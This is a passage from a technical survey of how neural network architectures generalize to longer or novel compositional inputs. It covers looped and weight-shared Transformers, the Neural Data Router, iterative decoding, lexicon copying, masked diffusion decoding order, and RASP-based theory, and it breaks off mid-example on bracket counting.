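Sharing weights makes every operation available at every depth, but the network still has to apply each one at the right time and to the right tokens. Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) tested this in *The Neural Data Router* with a task called compositional table lookup. The task has eight symbols and a set of randomly generated one-to-one functions, each named by a letter. Given the input `101 d a b`, the network should apply d to the symbol 101, then a to the result, then b, and output the final symbol. Training examples have one to five functions, and test examples have nine or ten. The researchers also tried the reverse format, `b a d 101`.

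All the Transformers in the table use the same weights in every layer. The numbers are mean accuracy on the test examples, in percent. Random guessing would score 12.5%.

| Encoder | Symbol first | Symbol last |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute positions | 13 | 12 |
| Relative positions | 23 | 13 |
| Relative positions and copy gate | 99 | 19 |
| Geometric attention | 16 | 15 |
| Geometric attention and copy gate (Neural Data Router) | 100 | 100 |

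With sharing alone, the network was at chance. One obstacle is that an ordinary layer transforms every token on every pass, including functions whose turn hasn't come. The last of ten functions has to survive nine such passes, compared with at most four in training. The copy gate lets a token skip a pass:

h_new = g ⊙ u + (1 − g) ⊙ h

Here h is the token's current vector, u is the update the layer computes, g is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1, and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. When g is 0, the token's vector does not change. The network computes g from the output of attention, so it can leave a token unchanged until the result needed to update it is available. At the start of training the gates are only about 5% open, which biases the network toward leaving tokens unchanged unless an update helps.

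With the gate, the network solved the task in one format but not the other. The network gives its answer at the last token. In `b a d 101`, the function applied last, b, comes first in the sequence, so its distance from the last token equals the number of functions. The network had learned to find this function by its relative position, so it failed at distances of nine and ten.

Geometric attention avoids this by looking for the closest match instead of a particular distance. For each pair of tokens, the network computes a matching probability P_ij. The attention weight is

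A_ij = P_ij × Π (1 − P_ik), multiplied over all tokens k closer to i than j is

If three tokens each match with probability 0.9, the nearest gets a weight of 0.9, the next 0.09 and the farthest 0.009. Distance affects the weights only through the order of the tokens, so a longer sequence requires no new position vectors. A learned term also biases each token toward matches on its left or right, and the researchers found this term crucial.

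A bidirectional LSTM, which reads the input in both directions, also scored 100% in both formats, because one of its directions always matches the order of the functions. In nested arithmetic, no single reading direction always matches the order of the operations. To evaluate `((4*7)+2)` modulo 10, a network has to compute 4 × 7 first, which gives 8, and then add 2. After training on expressions up to five operations deep, the Neural Data Router got 98% right at depths of seven and eight. None of the other models did well at those depths, although all of them handled the depths seen in training.

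These results show that sharing weights isn't enough for deeper problems, but not whether it is necessary, since the comparison didn't include a Neural Data Router with separate weights for each layer. The gate and the closest-match rule also suit tasks in which each step combines neighboring results, so they build in part of the solution, much as coupled positions do for addition.

### Facts that training never combined

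Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, isolated the effect of sharing more directly. To name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" without writing down intermediate steps, a network has to look up John Lennon first and Yoko Ono second. If only an early layer stores the fact about Lennon's marriage, later layers can't use it for the second lookup. When the network loops through the same shared layers, every fact available in the first loop is available again in the second.

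The experiment uses an artificial knowledge graph with 2,000 entities, 200 relations and 40,000 facts, each linking one entity to another through a relation. The model receives an entity and two relations and has to name the entity at the end of the chain. The training data includes all 40,000 facts individually, along with 273,600 two-step chains built from 95% of them. The other 5% appear only on their own. The systematicity test consists of nearly 2,000 chains made entirely from these isolated facts.

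The models were decoders with a block of four layers that ran one, two, four or eight times. With one pass, the model is an ordinary four-layer Transformer, and it failed completely. With two passes, it began to answer the new chains, but training took about 7,000 epochs to converge, compared with 2,000 for four passes. Training with four passes also took fewer hours, even though each step required more computation.

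The four-layer baseline has as many parameters as the looped models but uses less computation. Kohli and colleagues therefore also trained an eight-layer Transformer with separate layers, which matches two passes through a looped model in depth and computation and has twice as many layer parameters. Its score stayed at zero however long they trained it. It could recover the middle entity of a new chain but could not take the second step. This is strong evidence that sharing itself helps with recombination, at least on this task.

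The four-pass model fitted its training data after about 100 epochs, then learned to answer unseen chains built from the 95%. It learned to combine the isolated facts only after it was nearly perfect on those chains, thousands of epochs after fitting the training data. As on COGS, stopping training once the model seemed to have mastered familiar examples would have hidden the difference between the architectures.

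### More loops than in training

In 2024, Ying Fan and colleagues had already found that looped Transformers generalized better to longer inputs on tasks such as parity and binary addition. Kohli and colleagues point out that this approach assumes the right number of loops is known for each example. On these tasks, the input's length determines that number. If each loop processes one digit, a 40-digit string needs 40 loops, and the block performs the same operation at every length. The length of a question in ordinary language is a much poorer guide to how many steps it requires.

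A network could instead learn when to stop, as in the Universal Transformer, but this learned rule has to generalize too. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) describes a Universal Transformer with learned halting, tested on whether one point in a graph can be reached from another. The number of passes it used barely grew as the problems required more steps, and its accuracy was at chance on problems requiring eight or more steps.

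Kohli and colleagues trained their models without matching the number of loops to each example. For this test they used decoders without position encodings and a graph of 200 entities and ten relations. Training started with single facts and two-step chains. Whenever a model got 95% of held-out chains right, the researchers added chains one step longer, and they stopped when the model could no longer reach 95%.

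On an earlier version of the dataset, models trained on chains of up to 40 steps seemed to solve chains of 80. The group then swapped internal vectors between examples and found that the models were inferring the answer from the last few relations and ignoring the rest of the chain. To prevent this, each relation in the final dataset maps the 200 entities one-to-one onto each other, so every step affects the answer.

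A model that ran its four layers once learned chains of only two or three steps. A model trained with six loops learned up to 13 steps, and those trained with seven or eight learned up to 16. All of them did poorly on longer chains when run with the same number of loops as in training. With extra loops, the six-loop model reached 17 steps and the eight-loop model reached 24. Models trained with four or fewer loops didn't benefit from extra loops.

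The eight-loop model had an advantage because it trained on longer chains. When all models trained on chains of up to 12 steps, the six-loop model reached 14 steps and the eight-loop model reached 19. Across these comparisons, extra loops extended the range by a factor of about 1.2 to 1.6, far less than the false result had suggested. Ordinary Transformers with eight, 16 and 24 layers didn't generalize beyond their training depth. They also learned shorter chains than looped models of the same effective depth, so computation alone doesn't explain the gain.

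Another model used a random number of loops, between two and eight, for each training batch. It needed more than 1.3 million training steps to master chains of up to four steps, but very few more to master chains of up to 19. This is consistent with the hard part being to find a general rule for following a chain. With equal training data, it reached 19 steps, the same as the eight-loop model, despite using fewer loops on average.

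More loops can also make training harder. In Fu and colleagues' language models, training loss was higher with nine loops than with six for most of early training, and training with 12 loops failed completely.

### Why extra loops can hurt

Kohli and colleagues found that too many loops reduced accuracy, a problem known as overthinking. They measured the margin between the correct entity's score and the highest score among the other entities. This margin grew to a peak over successive loops and then shrank, so a correct answer could become wrong with more loops. The peak was lower for longer chains, so a smaller decline was enough to make the answer wrong. In models trained with a random number of loops, the margin shrank much more slowly.

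Stopping the loops at the right moment also helped. The group's rule stops them when the model's predicted probabilities hardly change from one loop to the next and are concentrated on a few answers. Without the second condition, models often stopped too early, because the probabilities could stop changing while still spread over many answers.

The benefit of extra loops depended on the model's initial parameters. In the main experiments, these parameters made the block leave its input unchanged. The researchers also trained a five-loop model five times from the usual random parameters, changing only the seed. One run gained nothing from extra loops, another improved without later losing accuracy, and the other three improved by varying amounts before further loops reduced their accuracy (overthinking).

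Labovich (2026), in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, analyzes the problem using fixed points, which are internal states that another loop leaves unchanged. If a model settles at a fixed point with the correct answer, more loops can't make the answer wrong. To settle there, the model has to shrink small deviations from one loop to the next, but this may also erase information about the input.

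A state consisting of a single number x, with input x_0, is enough to show this:

Input only at the start: x_(t+1) = 0.5 x_t, beginning with x_0
Input at every loop: x_(t+1) = 0.5 x_t + x_0

If the input enters only at the start, the state goes to 0 whatever the input was. If the input enters at every loop, the state goes to 2x_0 whatever its starting value, so earlier errors fade but the state still depends on the input.

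A real network can have several fixed points, so even without feedback it could send different inputs to different ones. Labovich proves that for almost all parameter settings these fixed points are isolated and don't depend on the input, so the input can only affect which one the network reaches. Training also provides little signal for improving that selection, since in the example 30 loops multiply a change in the input by 0.5^30, or about one billionth.

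Labovich tested the theory with one-layer models trained with up to 30 loops and run for 500 at test time. In the prefix sums task, the model reads a string of bits and outputs at each position whether the number of ones so far is odd. Training strings have 32 bits and the harder test strings have 512. The harder Sudoku puzzles make a standard solver backtrack more often than any training puzzle does. In the chess task, the model has to find the best move, with training puzzles rated below 1600 and harder test puzzles rated between 1600 and 2000.

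The table gives accuracy in percent, first at the training difficulty and then on the harder problems. Each entry is the mean of ten runs with the best combination of normalization, learning rate and, where it applies, feedback method.

| Task | Looped, input at every loop | Looped, input only at the start | 15 separate layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix sums | 100 → 99.9 | 95.0 → 0 | 60.3 → not compared |
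| Sudoku | 57.8 → 34.7 | 37.5 → 8.5 | 3.9 → 0.2 |
| Chess | 78.3 → 41.3 | 43.9 → 17.2 | 78.0 → 40.5 |

Feeding the input back helped on every task, but generalization to harder problems was mixed. On prefix sums, it was nearly perfect at 16 times the training length. This success also depended on limiting attention to a window of five positions, since models with RoPE failed on longer strings. It wasn't robust to the learning rate either, as the same design averaged 28.9% when the rate was ten times higher, with a standard deviation of 46.6 points. On Sudoku, the best looped model lost more than a third of its accuracy on harder puzzles, and on chess it was no better than a model with separate layers.

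The models with separate layers had about 12 times as many parameters as the looped models, which ran for 500 passes, so the comparison controlled for neither parameters nor computation. It shows that more parameters can't replace repetition on Sudoku, but a model with hundreds of separate layers might have done better than one with 15.

Normalization after each loop also helped, and the best accuracy on hard Sudoku was 13 points higher with it. It rescales the state, which limits the growth of deviations. In one Sudoku model, deviations near a fixed point shrank to 0.96 times their size with each loop in the direction where they shrank most slowly. When Labovich left the normalization out of the calculation, they grew to 5.59 times their size.

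A model can settle down and still give wrong answers. Labovich checked whether several Sudoku models settled, using five puzzles for each. One model settled on all five but solved only 21% of the hard test set, while another settled on two and solved 37%. Five puzzles are a small sample, but the result fits Labovich's conclusion that extra loops are reliable only if the model is stable, and that stability doesn't guarantee good answers.

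Kohli and colleagues' models received the input only at the start and still benefited from extra loops. This seems to contradict the theory, but the models needed only enough loops to finish a chain, whereas Labovich required the answer to persist for 500 loops. The shrinking margins suggest that the models reached the right answer but didn't stay there. Feeding the input back at every loop didn't stop their overthinking, so it can't be the whole solution.

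Wu, Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Looped Transformers with Layer Normalization Provably Learn the Power Method*, prove that extra loops help a simplified attention layer, without softmax or a feed-forward network, find the main direction of a set of vectors. The power method finds this direction by repeatedly multiplying a guess by a matrix computed from the vectors and rescaling the result to length one. After the layer has trained enough on a single step, each loop multiplies the error by a factor that approaches λ₂/λ₁, where λ₁ and λ₂ are the matrix's largest and next-largest eigenvalues. If λ₂ is half of λ₁, ten loops make the error about 1,000 times smaller. The guarantee also covers vectors from a different distribution, as long as they have length one. The layer doesn't need the input again at each loop because it changes only the guess, not the data vectors.

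### Small recursive models and Sudoku

Two small looped models attracted attention in 2025 for solving difficult puzzles. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), with 27 million parameters, solved 55.0% of the puzzles in the Sudoku-Extreme benchmark, and the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), with 7 million, solved 74.7%. The benchmark provides 1,000 training puzzles, each varied 1,000 times by swapping digits and applying the symmetries of the grid. Labovich points out that both models were tested only on problems from the training distribution and at the training depth. Their gains are therefore evidence that repeated layers suit such puzzles, but they do not show that extra loops allow a model to solve harder ones.

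In *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals*, Li, Muhtar and colleagues (2026) ran TRM for longer. Its accuracy peaked at 62.2% after 468 executed layers and fell to 58.1% after 1,872. Of the empty cells TRM had filled in correctly halfway through this run, it changed 20.9% to a wrong digit at least once in the second half. In 19.7% of cases, TRM no longer had the right answer 36 updates after first solving a puzzle.

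Li and colleagues blame the rule that each loop's output completely replaces the previous state. If a later loop overwrites a correct digit, the next loop has only the damaged version to work with. Their model, InfiLoop, moves only part of the way toward each new output:

h_t = h_(t−1) + γ_t (z_t − h_(t−1))

Here h is the state that the next loop receives, z_t is the block's new output and γ_t is a step size between 0 and 1. With γ_t = 1, this is the replacement rule in TRM. InfiLoop computes a score for each output and takes larger steps toward outputs with higher scores. The model was not given information about which outputs were correct, but it learned scores that fell as the number of wrong cells rose. The average step was about 0.40 while the model was searching and 0.91 when it completed a puzzle.

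After 1,872 layers, InfiLoop solved 90.9% of the puzzles. It changed only 2.4% of correct cells to a wrong digit in the second half of the run, and it kept every finished solution in the comparison. The two models have the same number of parameters and ran the same number of layers, so this comparison is better matched than most. Li and colleagues also trained a version without the scores, which takes steps of nearly constant size. It still solved 84.1%, so much of the benefit seems to come from averaging over loops, and the rest from recognizing good outputs.

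The researchers also disturbed the state slightly mid-run. In TRM, a disturbance of one part in 10,000 grew to about the size of the state itself within 12 updates. InfiLoop kept such disturbances small and lost none of its solutions. TRM receives the puzzle again at every loop, so this is another case where repeating the input doesn't guarantee a stable answer.

TRM's accuracy varied widely between experiments, probably because they used separately trained copies of the model. In a later experiment, a copy that Li and colleagues had retrained from the published recipe reached 83.65% after 24,960 layers, compared with the earlier peak of 62.2%. InfiLoop reached 92.4% after 3,744 layers and 92.74% after 24,960, so the extra layers barely improved its accuracy. In the main benchmark comparison, where each system uses its own inference procedure, InfiLoop scored 97.9%.

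InfiLoop's training used 504 executed layers per puzzle, so these tests go far beyond the training depth, but they use the same kind of puzzles. InfiLoop's lead over TRM was largest on puzzles with 60 empty cells, where it solved 59.5% and TRM solved 36.0%. These puzzles are hard, but still within the range of difficulty seen in training.

Extra loops also help more on some puzzles than on others. *Towards One-Loop Inference for Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that TRM's Sudoku accuracy rose from 54.25% with two loops to 81.40% with eight. On a benchmark of finding shortest paths through mazes, TRM scored 86.25% with two loops and 86.50% with 16.

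## Experiments on the form of the decoder

A looped Transformer passes internal vectors from one loop to the next. The loop can also run outside the network, with the model outputting an intermediate result and taking it as its next input. Other decoders copy words through a dictionary, attend in both directions over the text so far, or fill in the output in any order. These designs usually also change the attention mask, training loss or number of decoding steps, so few experiments isolate the effect of the decoder.

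### Solving one step at a time

In *Iterative Decoding for Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Ruiz, Ainslie and Ontañón (2021) trained an encoder-decoder Transformer to carry out one PCFG operation per round. In each round, the model completes the rightmost operation and outputs the rewritten instruction, which becomes its next input.

| Round | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `swap_first_last repeat copy J4 A9 N7 V8` | `swap_first_last repeat J4 A9 N7 V8` |
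| 2 | `swap_first_last repeat J4 A9 N7 V8` | `swap_first_last J4 A9 N7 V8 J4 A9 N7 V8` |
| 3 | `swap_first_last J4 A9 N7 V8 J4 A9 N7 V8` | `V8 A9 N7 V8 J4 A9 N7 J4` |

Round 1 only removes the word "copy", because copying leaves the string unchanged. Round 2 doubles the string, and round 3 swaps its first and last symbols. The model then adds a marker that ends the process.

In training, each round was a separate example with the correct input and output. This increased the productivity training set from 81,010 examples to 346,222, but Ruiz and colleagues trained the iterative and ordinary models for the same number of steps. The table gives the percentage of test outputs that were entirely correct, averaged over three runs.

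| Six-layer Transformer | Productivity, ordinary | Productivity, iterative | Systematicity, ordinary | Systematicity, iterative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute positions | 34.2 | 45.7 | 64.8 | 82.9 |
| Relative positions | 65.1 | 91.9 | 85.7 | 97.0 |
| Relative positions, copy decoder | 63.9 | 93.3 | 85.1 | 97.8 |

Iterative decoding makes the productivity test easier. An instruction with nine operations is longer than any in training, but one correct round reduces it to eight, which is within the training range. The model still has to copy the rest of a long instruction without errors, which may be why relative positions helped so much. Errors also accumulate over many rounds, as they do over the tokens of a long output.

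On Cartesian products, the iterative models' generalization depended heavily on how the task was divided into steps. The training examples had at most five numbers and five letters. One model generated a full row per round, pairing one number with every letter, and another generated a single pair per round. When they had access to all their earlier outputs, both got 100% with six numbers and five letters, compared with 14.3% for the ordinary model. With six letters, the pair-by-pair model still got 100%, but the row-by-row model got 0%, since it had learned to produce more rows than in training but not longer ones.

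On CFQ, iterative decoding lowered accuracy from 37.1% to 32.5%. The model wrote one clause of the database query per round, and CFQ lists these clauses alphabetically. Ruiz and colleagues suspect that having to find the next clause in alphabetical order in each round gave the model more chances to make mistakes.

The network and attention mask are the same in both kinds of model, so these gains don't come from a better decoder architecture. Iterative decoding adds correct intermediate results to the training data and lets the model do more computation at test time. For Cartesian products and CFQ, a program also prepares each round's input and assembles the answer. The comparison doesn't include a model that writes all the intermediate results in one long output, which would help separate these effects.

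### Copying through a dictionary

To make copying work on tasks like SCAN, whose inputs and outputs share no tokens, Akyürek and Andreas (2021), in *Lexicon Learning for Few-Shot Neural Sequence Modeling*, use a lexicon L, a table with a row for each input word and a column for each output token. The copy distribution becomes

p₂(w) = Σ_j α_j L(x_j, w)

where α_j is the attention to input word x_j and L(x_j, w) is the probability that this word translates to w. If the lexicon translates every word to itself, this is ordinary copying. If it translates "jump" to JUMP with probability 1 and attention puts 0.9 on "jump", JUMP gets a probability of at least 0.9 in p₂, even if the decoder has never produced it as part of a longer sequence.

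The simplest method of building the lexicon raised accuracy from 0% to 92% on SCAN's add-jump split and from 9% to 95% on a split that leaves the phrase "around right" out of training. COGS accuracy was 51% with the ordinary decoder, 66% with copying and 82% with the lexicon. Copying was enough for most tests of nouns in new roles, while the lexicon mainly helped with verbs, which change form between sentence and formula ("blessed" becomes `bless`).

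However, Akyürek and Andreas built this lexicon from the training data before training the network, and kept it fixed. Their simplest method pairs a word with an output token if they occur in exactly the same examples, with some exceptions for different words that share a translation and for very common words. When they instead started with a uniform lexicon and trained it along with the network, COGS accuracy was only 56%. The network can fit the training data without a good lexicon, so training provides little pressure to learn one.

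Results also depend on how the lexicon is built. A lexicon based on how often words and output tokens occur together scored 95% on add-jump but 2% on "around right". Since "around" occurred with "left" in the training data, this method linked "around" to the action of turning left.

All these experiments used LSTMs. Akyürek and Andreas write that the mechanism would be easy to add to a Transformer, but they didn't test this. The mechanism also translates only single words, but a word like "thrice" changes the structure of the whole output. On another small task, the lexicon model nearly matched human accuracy (79% compared with 81%), but its most frequent errors were on outputs longer than those in training. The evidence for dictionary copying is therefore strong for known structures with new words and weak for longer outputs.

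In *Enhancing Structural Inductive Biases of Sequence-to-Sequence Models for Semantic Parsing and Beyond*, Lindemann (2025) develops decoders that also handle word order separately. They first predict which output tokens each input word contributes, without ordering them, and then arrange all the tokens into a sequence. In `A cat smiled`, for example, "smiled" could contribute `smile.agent` and its brackets, and the second stage would put them in the right place. The multiset tagger that outperformed other treeless models on COGS works this way.

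Unlike the Google group's COGS taggers, these models don't need hand-designed labels for each task. They also fix the number of output tokens before ordering them, which avoids a separate decision about when to stop. But the training method and the procedure for generating output change along with the decoder, so the improvement can't be attributed to any one of the three.

### Learning to form questions

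Experiments on grammar separate the effects of the loss and the attention mask more clearly. To turn "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait" into a question, an English speaker moves "does" to the front. A model could learn a linear rule, which moves the first auxiliary verb in the sentence, or a hierarchical rule, which moves the auxiliary of the main verb. Both rules produce the correct question here, but for "My walrus who doesn't sing does move", the linear rule produces the ungrammatical "Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?"

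*Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) reports that Transformers trained from scratch strongly prefer linear rules. Its encoder-decoder models were trained to predict only the output sentence. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) tests whether this training objective caused the preference.

The researchers trained models on 50,000 pairs of statements and questions that fit both rules. Another 50,000 examples required only copying and included sentences like the one about the walrus who doesn't sing, so that this sentence type wasn't new. All test questions required the hierarchical rule, so a model that had learned the linear rule would score 0%. They also used existing tests of the same kind for German questions, passive sentences and changes of tense, and built a simpler one for subject-verb agreement.

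The table compares four of their designs. In language modeling, the input and output form one text, and the model is trained to predict every token. A prefix language model receives the same text, but its loss is computed only on the output.

| Design | Attention within the input | Tokens in the loss | English questions | German questions and passives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Causal | Input and output | 76% on average | High accuracy |
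| Prefix language model | Causal | Output | At most 60% on average | Matches the language model in some settings |
| Prefix language model | Both directions | Output | Below 60% | Fails |
| Encoder-decoder | Both directions | Output | Below 60% | Fails |

The first two designs differ only in the loss, and the two prefix models differ only in the attention mask. Predicting the input helped on English questions, and causal attention helped on German questions and passives. The encoder-decoder model also has separate stacks and more parameters (25 million compared with 18 million), so its failures don't show the effect of any single choice.

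The researchers varied depth, width and the number of attention heads without finding a design that matched the language model on English questions. They also trained GRUs, recurrent networks that read one token at a time. Like the Transformers, the GRUs learned the hierarchical rule for questions when trained as language models but not when trained to predict only the output, so the effect of the loss is not specific to Transformers.

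Ahuja and colleagues suggest that predicting whole sentences requires a model to learn many relations between words, and that hierarchical structure describes them all more simply than a separate linear rule for each. Their averages come from only five runs, which varied widely. At least one language model got 100% on every task, while others did worse. In the best setting for the causal prefix model, three of five runs also reached 100% on English questions, so the loss seems to affect how often training finds the hierarchical rule rather than whether it can.

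### A third rule

The encoder-decoder model did well at changing tense, but Ahuja and colleagues suspect that it hadn't learned the hierarchical rule there either. A test that compares two rules can be misleading if a third rule gives the same answers as one of them.

*What they do when in doubt* trained encoder-decoder Transformers on four strings such as `aaaabaaaa`, whose correct output is `b`. Two rules fit these strings, outputting the fifth symbol or outputting the middle one. The second rule counts as hierarchical because matching symbols surround the middle one on both sides. On strings of other lengths, 69% of runs always chose the middle symbol. But the middle symbol was also the rarest in every test string with more than one distinct symbol, so a rule of outputting the rarest symbol would have given the same results.

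In *Inductive Bias Is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Wilson and Frank (2023) repeated the experiment with additional test strings such as `abaaa`, whose middle symbol is `a` and whose rarest symbol is `b`. Of 100 Transformers, 79 followed the counting rule on every test string, and none consistently followed the hierarchical rule.

Wilson and Frank then tried to encourage the hierarchical rule by training on 40 strings of different lengths. All 100 models chose the rarest symbol every time. Adding brackets to mark the nested structure reduced this number to 70. When short strings were also more common than long ones, as in data produced by a recursive grammar, the number fell to 18, but still no model consistently chose the middle symbol.

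These results don't contradict those of Ahuja and colleagues. Wilson and Frank trained encoder-decoder Transformers to predict only a one-symbol output, a design similar to those that failed to learn the hierarchical rule for questions. However, the two experiments also differ in the amount of data and the kind of structure to learn. Neither group trained a language model on the strings of `a` and `b`, so we don't know whether a different loss would change the preference for counting.

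### Changing only the attention mask

*ENTP* (Ewer, Chae and colleagues, 2024) kept the usual next-token loss but removed the causal mask. Its encoder-only model predicts each token from all earlier ones, which can attend to each other in both directions, and recomputes every vector before predicting the next token. An ordinary decoder computes each token's vectors once and can't revise them when more tokens arrive.

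They designed a task called Count3 to bring out this difference. The next number in a sequence x_1, …, x_n is

#{(i, j) : x_i + x_j + x_n is divisible by n} mod n

where # means the number of pairs. Both n and x_n change whenever the sequence grows, so earlier intermediate results are of little use. The models saw 16 random numbers and had to predict the next 48. A small encoder learned the task almost perfectly, while decoders failed completely. A prefix decoder with two-way attention among the first 16 numbers also failed.

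In a related task, the divisor is fixed and the condition always involves the first number instead of the last, so a decoder can reuse its earlier work. Both designs got more than 99% of sequences entirely right on this task, which supports the explanation that Count3 is hard for decoders because they can't revise earlier vectors.

But removing the mask also increases computation. Generating n tokens takes work that grows as n³ for the encoder and as n² for a decoder that stores its earlier results. Ewer and colleagues also describe a program that a decoder could use to solve Count3 if it wrote about n intermediate tokens before each answer, so more decoding steps can make up for the mask's restriction.

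Count3 measures whether a model can learn a task at a familiar length, not whether it generalizes to longer inputs. To test length generalization, Ewer and colleagues trained models to add numbers of up to 10 digits and tested them on numbers of up to 15 digits. The encoder did better than the decoder, but this is only one small task, and the encoder again used more computation.

### Filling in the output in any order

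A masked diffusion model starts with a blank, or mask token, at every output position. It predicts all the blanks at once, using attention in both directions, then fills in one or more of them and repeats the process. In training, each token becomes a blank with probability λ, which is drawn at random for each example. The model minimizes the average of

−(1/λ) Σ log p(x_i | visible tokens)

where the sum runs over the blanks.

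*DUEL* (2026) points out that the same trained network produces a different distribution over outputs for each way of choosing which blanks to fill. Researchers can therefore change the decoding order while keeping the parameters, attention mask and loss the same. Kim and No (2026) compared two orders this way in *The Confidence Shortcut*. The usual method fills the blank where the model's top choice has the highest probability. In their alternative, each step provides information for the next.

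In 5997 + 1006 = 7003, adding the units produces a carry, which passes through the two middle columns because the digits in each add up to nine. The first digit of the answer is 5 + 1 + 1 = 7, but a model that fills it in before working out the carry may write 6. Starting with the units avoids this error, for the same reason that reversing the digits helps ordinary decoders.

Only one in ten random columns passes a carry along like this, so long chains are extremely rare in ordinary training data. Kim and No tested 32-digit additions with chains of at least 28 columns, which separates dependency length from input length. In their mazes, the model had to mark the path from start to goal, and the alternative order removed dead ends first. In ListOps, it had to give the value of every operation in a nested expression such as MAX(MIN(2, 5), 7), and the alternative order started with the innermost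 operations.

The table gives the percentage of outputs that are entirely correct. PUMA trains the model on partial answers filled in according to the model's own confidence, instead of answers with blanks at random positions.

| Test | Random blanks, by confidence | Random blanks, task order | PUMA, by confidence | PUMA, task order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, carry chains of 28 or more | 99.2 | 100 | 90.8 | 100 |
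| Mazes, corridors of 60 cells or more | 93.0 | 100 | 67.5 | 98.5 |
| ListOps, depth 5 (in training) | 99.6 | 99.6 | 83.0 | 78.2 |
| ListOps, depth 6 (not in training) | 33.0 | 33.0 | 20.3 | 18.3 |

On addition and mazes, the networks could already carry out the necessary steps but needed to do them in a better order. This is unusually clean evidence that the decoder alone has an effect, though the effect was small with ordinary training. But on mazes whose longest corridor had at least 20 to 30 cells, the alternative order lowered the ordinary model's accuracy from about 99% to 94 or 95%.

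On ListOps, accuracy in both orders fell to 33% on expressions just one level deeper than those in training, and to below 2% at depth 7. Being able to start with the innermost operations therefore didn't make the models generalize to deeper expressions. Kim and No's models used learned absolute position encodings, which may have added to the problem because deeper expressions tend to be longer.

Training on confident predictions made the long carry chains harder but helped with Sudoku, where PUMA raised accuracy on blank cells from 62.9% to 75.3%. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a Sudoku experiment in which choosing the order for filling in cells raised a masked diffusion model's accuracy from under 7% to about 90%. Ordinary next-token models with seven times as many parameters did worse, even though they had been trained with the order in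 which to solve the puzzles. *Scheduling Thoughts* (2026) reports further gains on Sudoku from an order learned for a model whose parameters stayed fixed.

The effect of generation order also depends on how well the model has learned the task. *Generation Order and Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) compares left-to-right and right-to-left generation on ten-digit addition. The order hardly mattered for nearly perfect models, but weaker models needed to work from right to left. Models that can generate in any order may also fail to use that ability. On computer code, *From Interface to Inference* (2026) finds that training a model to fill blanks in any order doesn't guarantee that its generation order will really differ from left to right.

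### Matching the steps and the output length

Diffusion models can save time by filling several blanks at once. In the standard design described in *On Powerful Ways to Generate* (2025), each step fills the same number of blanks, so a 100-token output takes 100 steps at one token per step and 25 steps at four.

When the model fills several positions in the same step, it chooses each token independently of the others. If `01` and `10` are equally likely answers, filling both positions at once will produce `00` or `11` half the time. Filling one position at a time avoids this, because the model can take the digit it has already filled in into account when it chooses the other. A comparison of decoders therefore has to use the same number of steps for each. Kim and No did this by filling one position per step in both orders.

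Most masked diffusion models also need the output length to be set in advance. In Kim and No's addition and maze tasks, the format determines this length, so the model never has to predict when to stop. *Any-Order Flexible Length Masked Diffusion* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) lets the model insert new blanks as it generates. On a maze-planning task, this model's success rate was about 60% higher than that of standard masked diffusion models. This suggests that a fixed length can hurt performance, but it doesn't show that the new model can handle outputs longer than those in training.

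Comparisons between diffusion and left-to-right models change even more factors at once. *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) matches the data, computation and hardware, but the models still differ in their attention masks and losses, and the diffusion model has an extra component that represents the current diffusion step. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) keeps the architecture and data fixed to isolate the order of prediction, but the attention mask changes along with the order.

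*Thinking Out of Order* (2026) found that left-to-right models did much worse when a prompt asked for the answer before the reasoning, while diffusion models kept their accuracy. This suggests that diffusion models depend less on the order of the text, but it doesn't show that they handle longer inputs or new combinations better. To test whether they handle longer inputs better, researchers would need to train both kinds of model on the same short examples and test them on longer ones, while controlling for the attention mask, loss and number of steps.

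## Theory: which generalizing solutions exist and which ones training finds

A trained model may fail on longer inputs because no single set of parameters solves the task at every length, or because such parameters exist but training found different ones. Both cases produce the same drop in accuracy, so experiments rarely distinguish them. Theorists can study the two separately, and most have worked on whether such parameters exist.

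### Programs that work at every length

In 2021, Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav introduced RASP, a programming language for describing computations in steps that a Transformer can carry out. Some steps transform each token separately, as the feed-forward network does, and others combine information from several tokens, as attention does. RASP has no loops, because a Transformer has a fixed number of layers.

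Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, used RASP-L, a restricted version of the RASP programming language, to predict when a decoder will generalize to longer inputs. They conjecture that generalization is likely if a single Transformer can solve the task at every length, a simple RASP-L program can solve it, and no shorter program fits the training data but fails on longer inputs. Their reasoning is that training tends to find the shortest program that fits. For example, if the training strings have at most 16 digits, a program that copies every digit and one that copies only the first 16 both fit. The second needs an extra check for the limit, so a learner with this bias would tend to copy every digit.

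In one task, the model receives two numbers, such as 2 and 5, and must count from the first to the second. A short program can do this by adding 1 to the last number written and stopping at the second number in the prompt. A decoder trained on sequences of up to 50 numbers counted almost perfectly on sequences of 100.

Other tasks fit the conjecture. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) lists counting, sorting, finding the most common symbol and copying strings without repeated symbols as tasks that have RASP-L programs and generalize. Addition, parity and copying strings with repeats have no known RASP-L program and don't generalize well. Repeats matter because a model can copy by finding the symbol it has just written in the input and outputting the one after it. If the input contains two 7s, this lookup has two possible results.

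However, a short program isn't necessarily easy to learn. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that large, randomly initialized Transformers mix many computations chaotically until training strengthens a useful one. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues present their conjecture as a predictive tool and don't claim that trained parameters resemble the program. RASP-L also lacks a complete formal definition, so it is hard to prove that a task has no RASP-L program.

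### Counting brackets

C-RASP, which Andy Yang and David Chiang introduced in 2024, does have an exact definition. Its only way to move information between positions is to count how many positions so far meet a condition. This is enough to check whether a string of brackets is balanced:

opens(i) = number of "(" up to position i
closes(i) = number of ")" up to position i
error(i) = closes(i) > opens(i)
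errors(i) = number of positions up to i where error is true
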